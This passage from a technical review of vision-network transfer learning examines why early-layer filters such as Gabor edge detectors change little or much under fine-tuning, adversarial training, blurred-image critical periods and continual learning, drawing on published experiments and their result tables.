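| Caltech-256, 60 images per class | 82.3 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| Indoor scenes | 76.4 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| Handwritten characters | 87.1 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 87.5 |

The learned gates raised accuracy by 2.5 points on average, and random gates raised it by 1.4. So more than half of the benefit came from mixing old and new filters, regardless of how the gates were set. Mixing probably reduces overfitting on datasets with fewer than 20,000 training images.

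The second column bears on whether training barely moves the early layers. Freezing the first half of the network improved accuracy on all seven datasets, including the handwritten characters, which look nothing like ImageNet images. If ordinary fine-tuning had left those layers almost unchanged, freezing them would have made no difference. So fine-tuning did move them, and on balance it made them worse for new images. The gains are mostly small, Guo and colleagues give no spread across repeated runs, and the first half of a ResNet-50 includes many layers beyond the edge detectors. Still, we would expect this pattern if the old features were useful and training disturbed them a little.

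### Retinal photographs and first layers that barely move

The strongest evidence that training barely moves early layers comes from medical images. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in about 250,000 photographs of the retina, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 96.7 per cent from ImageNet weights and 96.4 per cent from random weights. They also built a family of small, plain convolutional networks called CBR. The network CBR-Small, which has four convolutional layers and 2.1 million weights compared with ResNet-50's 23.6 million, scored 95.8 per cent with pretraining and 95.7 per cent without.

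Raghu and colleagues used CCA to compare each layer of the ImageNet-pretrained networks before and after training on the retinal photographs. The lowest layers changed least, and ResNet-50's first layer least of all, even though the networks had little to gain from the ImageNet features. ResNet-50's first layer also stayed close to its starting point when it was initialized randomly. Random filters contain no useful features to preserve, so usefulness can't be the only reason that first layers persist.

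CCA can make first layers look more alike than they are, but two other observations support the same conclusion. ResNet-50's randomly initialized first-layer filters still looked much like the original noise after training. Raghu and colleagues also measured how similar pairs of ResNet-50 first layers were to each other, both before and after training. The similarity before training accounted for much of the variation in similarity afterwards, with an R² of 0.75 in one comparison and 0.84 in another. CBR-Small showed no such relationship. So in the large network, the first layer's final state depended heavily on its initial state.

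CBR-Small's filters changed far more. Training on the retinal photographs erased some of the Gabor filters it had when it started from ImageNet weights, and it never developed any when it started from random weights. Judging from pictures of the filters, this matches what the usefulness explanation predicts for features that a task doesn't need. ResNet-50 kept its Gabor filters on the same photographs, but this is weak evidence of whether it needed them.

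The same CCA scores provide one sign that early features are useful. In the lowest two stages of the networks, pretrained layers stayed closer to their starting points than randomly initialised ones did. Raghu and colleagues attributed this gap to real feature reuse. It might also come from the weights' scale, since ImageNet training and random initialisation produce weights of different sizes.

Scale turns out to matter a good deal. To isolate it, they drew every weight in a layer at random from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the layer's ImageNet weights. This destroys the features but keeps the scale. ResNet-50 then learned markedly faster than from an ordinary random start, and on the retinal photographs it also kept much of the advantage in accuracy:

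| Retinal photographs used for training | ImageNet weights | ImageNet scale only | Ordinary random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 94.6 | not reported | 92.2 |
| 10,000 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 93.3 |
| 50,000 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.3 |
| 100,000 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 95.9 |

With 10,000 photographs, scale alone recovered 1.1 of the 1.5 points that the full weights gained. Part of the lasting effect that Yosinski and colleagues saw after a full training run could therefore have come from scale, which their experiments did not separate from features. With 5,000 photographs, the gain from pretraining also depended on the network. ResNet-50 gained 2.4 points, while two of the larger CBR networks, each about a third its size, gained only 0.1 and 0.3.

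Even on these photographs, scale doesn't explain all of the benefit. When Raghu and colleagues copied ImageNet weights into only the lowest part of ResNet-50, the first layer gave the largest single improvement in learning speed. They then filled that layer with Gabor filters generated from a formula and scaled to match the learned ones, and the network learned just as fast. So striped filters of roughly the right scale are useful at the start of training on retinal photographs, whatever their exact weights. The erased filters in CBR-Small suggest that a feature can help early in training and still disappear by the end.

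In another experiment, Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned from checkpoints saved at different points in ImageNet training. The gain in learning speed had almost stopped growing by checkpoint 10, but on photographs and clip art, the gain in final accuracy kept growing until about checkpoint 60. Much of the speed seems to come from the early part of pretraining, when the first layers and the scale of the weights mostly take shape, while the higher accuracy needs something that develops later.

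Raghu and colleagues also froze the lower layers at their ImageNet weights and trained only the rest. On the retinal photographs, these frozen layers did much better than frozen random ones, so the ImageNet features were useful for the task. On chest X-rays the difference was smaller. Performance was the same whether the upper layers started from ImageNet weights or random ones, so breaking the co-adaptation between layers did not cause the loss that Yosinski and colleagues had found. Raghu and colleagues suggest that the upper layers have to change so much for a medical task that they learn to fit the frozen layers in the process.

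### Why a first layer may move so little

The gradient at the first layer can be small or large, so small gradients may not explain why early layers stay the same. The gradient for a first-layer weight is a product of terms from all the layers above, so it shrinks on the way down if most of those terms are below 1, but if most are above 1 it grows and the first layer receives the largest updates. The result depends on the architecture and the scale of the weights, and normalisation and skip connections are used partly to prevent both extremes. At a transformer's patch embedding, for example, the gradient can be large.

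Small gradients are a particularly poor explanation for the retinal experiments, because Raghu and colleagues trained those networks with Adam. This variant of gradient descent divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, which largely removes the effect of overall differences in gradient size between layers. At their learning rate of 0.001, a weight whose gradient kept the same sign for 1,000 steps would move by about 1, far more than the size of a typical first-layer weight. If the first layer barely moved over many thousands of steps, its gradients must mostly have changed direction and cancelled out.

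One reason could be that the rest of the network had already reduced the loss, leaving no consistent direction in which to improve the first layer. Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by a chain of weights that all start at 1, and a new task requires an output twice as large. With small steps, gradient descent changes all the weights equally, so each grows until their product is 2. Each weight grows by 41 per cent in a chain of two, 15 per cent in a chain of five (about CBR-Small's depth), and only 1.4 per cent in a chain of fifty. Real networks are not chains of single numbers, and ResNet-50's skip connections shorten many of the paths through it, but the toy network suggests why a first layer might move less when many other layers can provide part of the required change.

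The shares become unequal if the weights differ in size. In a chain of two weights, a and b, with an input of 1 and an error e in the output, the gradient is eb for a and ea for b, so the larger weight receives the smaller gradient. With small steps, a² and b² change by the same amount. If a starts at 2 and b at 0.5, doubling the output brings a to 2.15 and b to 0.93. The first weight grows by 7 per cent and the second by 86 per cent because of their starting sizes, not because of anything about the features.

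Batch normalisation, which most modern convolutional networks use, has a related effect. It rescales each filter's output to a standard range, so doubling a filter's weights does not affect the rest of the network. But doubling the weights halves the gradient and makes the weight vector twice as long, so one step of plain gradient descent rotates that vector by only about a quarter as much. This may partly explain why copying the scale of the ImageNet weights affects how a network trains, though Raghu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

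Each unit also needs to change less in a wider network. Suppose an output is the sum of N units, each with a weight of 1/√N. To change the output by 1, gradient descent needs to change each unit by only 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000. Width probably matters less than depth in the first layer, since ResNet-50 has only twice as many filters there as CBR-Small (64 versus 32).

A low learning rate or a short training run adds to all of these effects. None of them depends on whether the layer contains edge detectors or noise.

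### Does a small movement matter?

A layer that hardly moved during training may not have needed training. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) tested this directly in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* They trained networks from random weights, then reset one layer at a time to its exact initial weights and measured the error without retraining. In the 2022 journal version, they call a layer "robust" if resetting it does little harm and "critical" if accuracy collapses.

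In a small fully connected network for recognising handwritten digits, the first layer was critical and the others were robust. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the critical layers were also near the image, and the robust ones were near the output. In residual networks, the critical layers were spread out and tended to include the first block of each stage, where the size of the activation maps changes.

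Deeper residual networks depended less on any one block. On ImageNet, resetting a single block (other than the first of each stage) raised ResNet-50's error from 34.7 to 38.5 per cent on average, but raised ResNet-152's only from 31.7 to 32.4. Widening the fully connected networks similarly made them depend less on each layer after the first. Both results fit the idea that spare capacity lets some layers stay close to their initial weights. But when Zhang and colleagues reset all the robust layers together, the network usually failed, although they could reset about half if they chose the layers carefully.

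Replacing any layer of the digit network with newly drawn random weights, instead of its original ones, reduced accuracy to chance, even for layers that were robust to a reset. The rest of the network had evidently learned to work with the particular random weights it started with. Those weights persisted through training and fit the layers above, although they had not been useful for the task beforehand.

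How far a layer had moved did not reliably predict whether it was critical. Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relationship in the digit network. In VGG16, the critical layers had moved farther on average, but some robust layers contained individual weights that had moved a long way. In residual networks, the relationship was weak and became even less clear when they added weight decay and batch normalisation. They doubted that larger gradients near the image explained why the first layer was critical, because the change from critical to robust was too abrupt.

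A small change in a first-layer filter's weights can alter its output a great deal. For example, a filter with weights 1 and −1 subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, so it gives zero on any evenly lit patch and responds only to edges. If training adds 0.05 to both weights, making them 1.05 and −0.95, the filter moves by 5 per cent of its length and its cosine with the old one is 0.999. But a plain patch that is 100 units brighter than average now produces a response of 10, as strong as the old filter's response to an edge with a contrast of 10. This added sensitivity can have a large effect because broad differences in brightness account for most of the variance in photographs.

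The reset experiments started from random weights, so they don't show what happens when someone restores pretrained weights after fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from ResNet-50. Neyshabur and colleagues classed its first convolution as critical on chest X-rays, although the same architecture's first layer barely moved in *Transfusion*. Later layers may rely on even a small change in that layer.

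### Same scale, with and without the features

Separating the two explanations requires comparing trained and random filters that have the same scale and learn at the same rate. Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) came closest to this in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*. They trained four architectures on five medical datasets from three starting points: ordinary random weights, random weights with the same scale as the ImageNet-trained weights, and the ImageNet-trained weights. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. The scores are multiplied by 100 and use different measures for different datasets, so they can only be compared within a row.

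| Images (number) | ResNet-50: random | ResNet-50: scale only | ResNet-50: full weights | DeiT-S: random | DeiT-S: scale only | DeiT-S: full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs (3,662) | 84.5 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 68.4 | 72.1 | 89.4 |
| Mammograms (10,239) | 91.9 | 93.3 | 95.7 | 90.7 | 89.5 | 94.9 |
| Skin lesions (25,331) | 66.4 | 63.5 | 79.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 | 82.4 |
| Chest X-rays (224,316) | 79.6 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 74.0 | 73.4 | 79.2 |
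| Lymph node tissue (327,680) | 94.8 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 92.1 | 91.6 | 96.2 |

For ResNet-50 on the two largest datasets, the features added almost nothing beyond what scale alone provided, which agrees with *Transfusion*. On the three smaller datasets, they added between 2.4 and 16 points. For DeiT-S, they added at least 4.6 points on every dataset. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that *Transfusion* examined a special case, convolutional networks trained on plenty of images that look little like ImageNet.

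They also copied ImageNet weights into only the lower part of each network and gave the upper part random weights of the same scale. In DeiT-S, the early blocks accounted for most of the benefit, and a network with just the first five of its twelve blocks did about as well as the whole. With the ImageNet weights, some attention in the early blocks was local and some covered the whole image. With random weights of the same scale, those blocks never learned to attend locally. The early features were therefore useful, because the network could not have learned them from the medical images alone. In ResNet-50, the benefit, where there was any, was spread more evenly over the layers.

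These scores explain why pretraining helps, but not why early layers stay the same. Matsoukas and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved, which bears on that second question. Networks that started with the full ImageNet weights generally stayed closer to their starting point than those that started with only the scale of those weights, especially where pretraining had helped most. Resetting one of their layers to its starting weights also did less harm, so they depended less on the changes made in training. Since the scale and the best learning rate found were the same for both, inertia that affects any filters equally can't explain this difference.

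An early layer's stability depends partly on how well the rest of the network starts out, so edge detectors that survive training do not necessarily survive because they are useful. When Matsoukas and colleagues copied only the lower layers of a trained network, those layers changed more than when they copied the whole network. The copied filters and the images were the same in both cases, but the upper layers started with random weights instead of trained ones. Random upper layers begin with a large loss and pass down gradients that have little to do with how useful the filters are, which is probably enough to change them. Some layers also changed a lot whatever the starting point, including the patch embedding in the transformers and the early layers of Inception.

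The two explanations are hard to separate. Replacing trained early filters with random ones of the same scale removes the features, but it also breaks their fit with the layers above, which would make any filters move. An experimenter could avoid this by pretraining two copies of a deep VGG network on ImageNet, one in the ordinary way and the other with its first layer frozen at random weights, which such networks seem to tolerate. Each copy's upper layers would then fit its own first layer. The experimenter could match the scale of the two first layers, unfreeze everything, and fine-tune both copies on the same new images. If the random filters moved as little as the Gabor filters, the quality of the features would have little to do with their persistence. None of these studies ran that comparison.

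Juodelyte and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared sharp and fuzzy first-layer filters, each paired with upper layers that fitted them. Neither set changed much. Given the very low learning rate, this seems to be more because the filters already fitted the layers above them and training moved them slowly than because training favors any particular kind of edge detector.

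## What kinds of further training do change early features?

In ordinary fine-tuning, early layers tend to stay close to their old weights when their filters suit the layers above and the learning rate is low. They should move more if the new images differ at the pixel level, if the training objective makes edge detectors a weakness, or if the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) takes larger steps in the layers closest to the input. There is evidence for each of these, but most of it comes from accuracy, gradients or separately trained networks rather than from tracking features. Timing also matters, since a network that trains on blurred images for too long never fully recovers when they become clear.

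### Corrupted images

Engineers who fine-tune only part of a network usually choose the last few layers. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one block of layers at a time, including the first, and froze the rest. The networks had already been trained on a large dataset, and the new datasets were small. One had 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with strong corruptions such as noise, blur or frost. Another, CIFAR-Flip, left the photographs unchanged but reversed the numbering of the ten labels. The table gives the accuracy of residual networks on new images of the same kind.

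| New data | What changed | No fine-tuning | All layers | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 (first block) |
| Corrupted ImageNet | Pixels | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 (first block) |
| Living-17 | Kinds of animal within each class | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 (a middle block) |
| Entity-30 | Kinds of object within each class | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 (a middle block) |
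| CIFAR-Flip | Labels | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 (last layer) |
| Waterbirds | Link between bird and background | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 (last layer) |
| CelebA | Link between hair colour and gender | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 (last layer) |

Some of the gains over full fine-tuning are small, and the gain on Living-17 is within the variation between repeated runs. The location of the best block is more striking than the size of the gains. On corrupted CIFAR-10, tuning the first block helped even with one image per class, though its advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as the number of images grew.

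Lee and colleagues explain that a corruption changes local pixel patterns but not the objects or their labels, so only the part of the network that processes pixels directly needs to change. Suppose the corruption multiplies an image's pixel values x by an invertible matrix A. If the first layer's weights are B, replacing them with BA⁻¹ gives BA⁻¹Ax = Bx, so the later layers receive the same input as they did for the uncorrupted image. Lee and colleagues proved that in a two-layer network a new first layer can always undo such a corruption, while a new last layer sometimes can't, because the old filters may miss part of the corrupted image.

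When a network is fine-tuned on corrupted images, a filter has to change its weights to keep its response to a scene. If the corruption halves every pixel value, the filter's weights must double, a relative distance of 1, for an edge to produce the same activation as before. To undo a blur, the filter would have to amplify fine detail, which would change the pattern of its weights as well as their size. Large weight changes after fine-tuning on corrupted images are therefore weak evidence that the network has lost its edge detectors.

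Full fine-tuning can do worse than training only the first layer because it also changes layers that were already right. Suppose a network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the first-layer weights. It starts with v = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, and the new task requires x₁ + x₂. The few new examples all have x₁ = 0. If we train only the first layer, b₂ rises to 1 and the network is correct for all inputs. If we also train v, gradient descent with small steps ends at v = 1.27 and b₂ = 0.79. The network still fits every new example because vb₂ = 1, but its response to x₁ is now 27 per cent too strong. Lee and colleagues proved that this kind of error can occur in a linear network when there are too few new examples to cover what the network learned before.

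These accuracy scores show which layers it helps to change, but not which layers ordinary fine-tuning changes. Lee and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of one block of a CIFAR-10 network, then fine-tuned either one part of the network or all of it. When the noise was in the first block, tuning only that block restored accuracy to 92.5 per cent, compared with 87.8 for all layers, 48.0 for the third block and 33.7 for the last layer. Tuning either of these later parts alone did not make up for the damaged early features.

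They also divided the size of each layer's gradient by the size of its weights, and found that this ratio was larger in whichever block they had damaged. Ordinary fine-tuning would therefore probably change the first block most, relative to the size of its weights, when the problem is in that block. When they used the ratio to set each layer's learning rate, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 rose from 79.9 to 81.4 per cent.

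Early layers can also adapt without labels. Lee and colleagues used a method that adjusts the network on each test image to make its predictions for several altered copies more confident and consistent, and they let the changes accumulate from image to image. On corrupted CIFAR-10, adapting only the first layer raised accuracy from 67.8 to 75.4 per cent, while adapting every layer raised it to 69.7 per cent. On corrupted ImageNet, adapting the first block of a transformer raised accuracy from 46.5 to 49.0 per cent, while adapting every layer reduced it to 1.8 per cent.

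The evidence that large pretrained transformers need new early features is weaker. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on 100 tissue images from a hospital that was not in the earlier training data. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), tuning only the patch embedding gave 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.3 for tuning all layers. With AdamW, the two methods gave 96.9 and 96.4, but the network already scored 96.2 before fine-tuning on the new hospital. On satellite images from a new region, tuning the patch embedding made almost no difference with either optimiser, while tuning the last three blocks added 4 to 10 points.

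### Training against adversarial perturbations

Changing the objective can produce a very different first layer even when the photographs come from the same dataset. An adversarial perturbation changes each pixel by a tiny amount, chosen to make the network's prediction as wrong as possible. Ordinary networks typically misclassify every image perturbed this way. Adversarial training defends against these perturbations by finding them during training and training the network on the perturbed images.

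In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same 13 architectures. They scaled each 3-by-3 filter so that its largest weight was 1 and described it as a mixture of nine basic patterns. They then scored how much the mixtures differed between the two groups, where 0 means identical distributions. Across all layers, the score was 0.55 for CIFAR-10, 0.16 for CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for ImageNet.

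In the CIFAR networks, the difference was small in most layers but large in the first layer and the last fifth of the layers. The first-layer difference disappeared when Gavrikov and Keuper pooled that layer's filters with those of the second, so the early change was confined to the first layer.

The first layers of the normally trained networks had the usual variety of filters. Almost all the adversarially trained first layers had many filters that added up the colour values at a single pixel and ignored its neighbours. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters act as thresholds, because the next step replaces negative totals with zero.

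This could help because a threshold can remove small perturbations. The CIFAR attacks can change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour can therefore be off by about 0.06, enough to create or erase a faint edge. But a unit that outputs a pixel's brightness minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative, gives zero for a pixel at 0.3 with or without the perturbation. It still passes on the perturbation of a pixel at 0.8, so each unit removes the perturbation only from some parts of the image. When Gavrikov and Keuper plotted the activations for a picture of a cat, some filters removed the perturbation from the cat and others from the background or foreground.

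This limits how far one can generalise from the finding that first layers resemble one another across tasks. Chowers and Weiss attributed that resemblance to image statistics, assuming that labels do not depend on how much of a simple pattern an image contains. An attacker chooses each perturbation with the correct label in mind, which may break that assumption. The networks with the new filters were also less accurate on unperturbed images, though the filters may not be the cause. Average accuracy was 86.9 per cent for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and 92.2 per cent for the ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the averages were 60.7 and 78.5 per cent, respectively.

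However, Gavrikov and Keuper compared separately trained networks, not one network before and after adversarial fine-tuning. They left out the first layers of the ImageNet networks because those filters are larger than 3 by 3, though they expected similar results in those layers. The low ImageNet score is hard to interpret because the ImageNet networks were smaller and less robust to attacks.

A network that already has good edge detectors might become robust without losing them. In *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019) replaced the first layers of several convolutional networks with filters that had to follow the Gabor formula, though training could still adjust the formula's parameters. This consistently improved robustness on four datasets of digits and small photographs. Striped filters are therefore compatible with robustness, so adversarial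 fine-tuning need not replace every Gabor filter with a threshold.

### The optimiser and the patch embedding

The optimiser can determine how much an early layer's weights change. SGD normally uses one learning rate for the whole network, so a layer with five times the gradient takes a step five times as large. Adam and AdamW mostly cancel such differences.

Kumar, Shen and colleagues measured each layer's gradient in seven pretrained networks just before fine-tuning (*How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, 2022). In the vision transformers and in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that also starts by cutting the image into patches, the gradient was far larger at the first layer, called the embedding layer, than at the other pretrained layers. The first layer's gradient did not stand out in two older residual networks.

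They then fine-tuned each network on five datasets and tested it on images that differed from the training set, such as photographs after training on sketches. The table gives the average accuracy on these test images. For the convolutional networks, the "embedding layer" includes the first stage or block as well as the first convolution.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | SGD, embedding layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
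| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.8 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 75.8 | 75.6 | 77.0 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 68.2 | 70.7 | 71.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.3 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| BiT ResNet-50 | 73.1 | 73.6 | 74.4 |
| BiT ResNet-101 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 75.6 |

On test images unlike those in training, SGD scored 72.0 per cent on average, AdamW 76.0, and SGD with a frozen embedding layer 76.7. Freezing that layer, which holds less than 1 per cent of the weights, made little difference under AdamW (76.5), as expected if AdamW already kept it from changing too much. On images like those in training, all the methods scored between 90 and 92 per cent, so an engineer who tested only on those could easily overlook SGD's lower score on unfamiliar images.

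When Kumar and colleagues left CLIP ViT-B/16's embedding layer trainable but cut its learning rate to a fifth, accuracy rose from 67.9 to 75.0 per cent, which was most of the gain they got from freezing the layer. This supports the explanation that plain SGD moves the layer too far. But some of the SGD scores are unreliable. When the same network was trained on sketches and tested on photographs, the 90 per cent confidence interval over three runs was 18 points either side of the average with plain SGD, compared with 0.7 when the embedding layer was frozen.

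The large gradients could come from the architecture or from the pretraining optimiser, since the newer networks were pretrained with AdamW and the older ones with SGD. Kumar and colleagues tested this by pretraining the same ResNet-50 with each optimiser. The first layer's gradient was smaller than those of the other layers after SGD pretraining, but larger after AdamW pretraining. Making the network start with separate patches, as a transformer does, changed this only slightly.

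Early layers therefore don't always receive small updates. The same architecture can have its smallest or its largest gradients in the layers near the image, depending on who pretrained it and how. The comparison also depends on whether gradients are adjusted for the number of weights in each layer. When Kumar and colleagues made this adjustment, the first layer had the larger gradient in both versions of ResNet-50, by a factor of two or three after SGD and more than ten after AdamW. Most of the evidence that early layers change little comes from convolutional networks, and it may not apply to a transformer fine-tuned with SGD.

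Still, a large gradient before the first step does not show how far a layer eventually moves, and it is not the only reason freezing helps. In the ResNet-50 experiment, freezing the first layers improved accuracy on shifted images by 1.7 points after SGD pretraining and 1.9 after AdamW pretraining, even though the gradients were very different. Kumar and colleagues did not track features either, but their results fit those of Matsoukas and colleagues, who found that a transformer's patch embedding changed a good deal whatever weights it started from.

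When fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 with SGD on the tissue images, Lee and colleagues got their best result by training only the patch embedding, while Kumar and colleagues raised accuracy from 86.8 to 94.3 per cent by freezing it. The results probably differ because of the images used for fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues used images from the hospital on which they tested, so the embedding could adjust to that hospital's colours and lighting. Kumar and colleagues used images from other hospitals, so adjusting to those could lower accuracy at the test hospital.

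### Blurred images early in training

A network that has trained for a long time on one kind of image may not adapt fully to another. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, showed this by simulating the effect of a cataract. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs shrunk from 32 pixels wide to 8 and enlarged again, which removed the fine detail. After a set number of epochs, they switched to clear photographs and trained for 160 more, so every network saw the same number of clear images.

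If the training images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up with a much higher error, up to three times that of a network trained only on clear images. Achille and colleagues called the sensitive window a critical period, after the stage in an animal's life when a sensory deficit does lasting harm. To locate it, they blurred the images for 40 epochs, starting at different times. The harm was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, and blurring late in training had little or no effect.

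The effect does not depend on a falling learning rate. It also appeared with a constant rate, though over a longer period. In the original setup, the rate fell by 3 per cent per epoch, so a network that first saw clear images after 100 epochs would have learned from them at only 5 per cent of the original rate. The effect also appeared with Adam, in a residual network, and in a fully connected network for handwritten digits. It was larger in deeper networks.

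The kind of change mattered too. Turning the images upside down or shuffling their labels early in training did no lasting harm. Replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues argue that the network learns from blurred images that there is no fine detail to use, whereas it learns very little from noise.

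To study the mechanism, they used Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions depend on its weights. Its total over all the weights is

tr F = E ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²

where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for image x, and the average is over images and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. If a weight has low Fisher information, changing it slightly has little effect on the output. The total rose steeply early in training and then fell, even as accuracy continued to improve slowly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell at nearly the same time.

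Achille and colleagues conclude that the network can shift work between its layers while Fisher information rises, but not afterwards. Fisher information also approximates the curvature of the loss. They describe the network as passing through a narrow, steep region while it learns its main features, then settling in a wide valley, where it stays even if the images change. The fall in Fisher information and the loss of flexibility happen close together, which supports this account but does not prove that the fall causes the loss of flexibility.

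The experiment also provides limited evidence about edge detectors. In a network trained on clear images, most of the Fisher information was in the third to fifth layers. After 100 epochs of training on blurred images, more of it was in the sixth and seventh, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after training switched to clear images. The lowest layers' share hardly changed. So the lasting damage seems to have been mainly in how the network combined simple features, although a layer's share of Fisher information can't show what its filters detect.

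Critical periods also occur in networks much simpler than those used for photographs. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found them in networks without the step that sets negative values to zero. Their networks had two parallel pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs were added together. When they stopped one pathway from learning for the first 150 epochs, the other learned all the features and kept them. The same interruption between epochs 750 and 900 had almost no effect. An interruption between these two periods affected only the features that the network had not yet learned.

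A simplified version shows why depth matters. Suppose each pathway is a chain of D equal weights whose product, K, is its contribution to the output. Under gradient descent, K grows at a rate proportional to

K^(2 − 2/D) × (remaining error)

If one pathway's contribution is four times the other's, the two grow at the same rate with one layer, but the larger grows four times as fast with two layers and eight times as fast with four. With more than two layers, the ratio between their contributions therefore increases. Both pathways learn by reducing the same error, so once the leading pathway has removed it, the other has nothing left to learn from. When Kleinman and colleagues permanently removed one feature from the leading pathway, the pathway that had started late learned that feature and no others.

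This shows how a feature can persist just because it came first and left no error to correct, even if another would have worked equally well. Blurred photographs may have a similar effect, with coarse patterns corresponding to the leading pathway and fine patterns to the late starter. That would also fit the milder effect of random noise, which gives neither kind of pattern a real lead. But this is only an analogy, because the blur affected the whole network's input. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) similarly distinguishes the linear result, in which one half of the network compensates for a defect in the other, from cases where an entire network becomes harder to train.

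### When to expect early features to move

Fine-tuning a large, fully trained network on similar photographs, with AdamW and a low learning rate, should change early features the least. Reversing the labels would make little difference, because the last layer can adjust to them.

Training on noisy, blurred or differently lit images is more likely to change the early layers, especially if the labels stay the same and the later layers already work well. With only a few hundred such images, training the first block alone may work better. But freezing the patch embedding is safer if the network will later handle images from other cameras or hospitals.

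SGD is particularly risky for the early features of a network pretrained with AdamW. Before fine-tuning, one can compute each layer's gradient on a few batches of the new images and divide its size by the size of the layer's weights. If this ratio is much higher for the first layer than for the others, SGD will change that layer quickly at first, and lowering its learning rate alone may be enough to prevent this. Early layers also change more when the upper layers are randomly initialized. Small networks can lose features that large ones keep; for example, CBR-Small lost its Gabor filters.

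Adversarial fine-tuning is harder to predict. The objective favours different first-layer filters, at least in networks trained from scratch on small photographs, but in a pretrained network the later layers may be easier to change. Testing this would require comparing the filters before and after fine-tuning, including their responses to both old and new images, since a filter that has adjusted to blur may respond to a blurred scene as it used to respond to the clear one, and now respond quite differently to the clear one.

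## What happens to early features when a network learns many tasks in sequence?

In continual learning, a network trains on one task after another without full access to the earlier images. A network that learns to tell cats from dogs and then trains on ships and trucks often becomes much worse at telling cats from dogs, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Most of this loss seems to arise in the later layers. However, part of the best-known evidence that early layers stay stable is a similarity score that can miss changes in individual features. In a small 2026 experiment that tracked individual features, the early ones grew stronger.

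### Forgetting after one change of task

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five. The networks typically trained for 30 epochs on airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, then for 30 on dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each task had its own last layer, and the two tasks shared the rest of the network. The experiment used three convolutional designs: VGG, ResNet and DenseNet.

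CKA comparisons of each stage of the network before and after the second task showed that the lower stages changed little and the higher ones changed a lot. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where the labels stayed the same but the kinds of images under each label changed. For example, "aquatic mammal" might mean dolphins in the first task and whales in the second.

A high CKA between early layers before and after a second task is weak evidence by itself that the original features persisted, because separately trained networks can also score high. Two studies of unlearning methods, which try to remove the influence of certain training images, provide examples. Researchers judge these methods against a model retrained without those images, normally from random weights. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports a CKA of about 0.9 between the original and retrained models in the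 first three of the four layers compared. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) also found highly similar early layers across its pairs of models, including pairs with a retrained one.

Ramasesh and colleagues got better evidence by resetting layers. After the second task, they restored the highest stages to their earlier weights and left the lower stages as they were. Accuracy on the first task rose significantly, and by more than when they restored the lowest stages instead. The restored upper stages could therefore still use much of what the changed lower stages produced. In another test, they kept the lower stages from the second task and retrained only the last few stages on the first task, which brought accuracy almost back to its original level.

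They also fitted a new linear readout to the activations from all stages. The table gives percentage accuracy on the first task.

| | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 86.9 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| After the second task | 47.5 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| After the second task, with a new linear readout | 80.2 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Untrained network with a linear readout | 44.7 | 42.0 | 54.3 |

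The new readout recovered 83 to 96 per cent of the lost accuracy, so most of the information needed for the first task was still in the network. A readout of this kind relied most on the final layers before the second task, and more on earlier layers afterwards.

Part of the forgetting came from the new last layer, which started with random weights. When Ramasesh and colleagues trained only that layer for up to five epochs before training the whole network, the network forgot less and learned the second task about as well.

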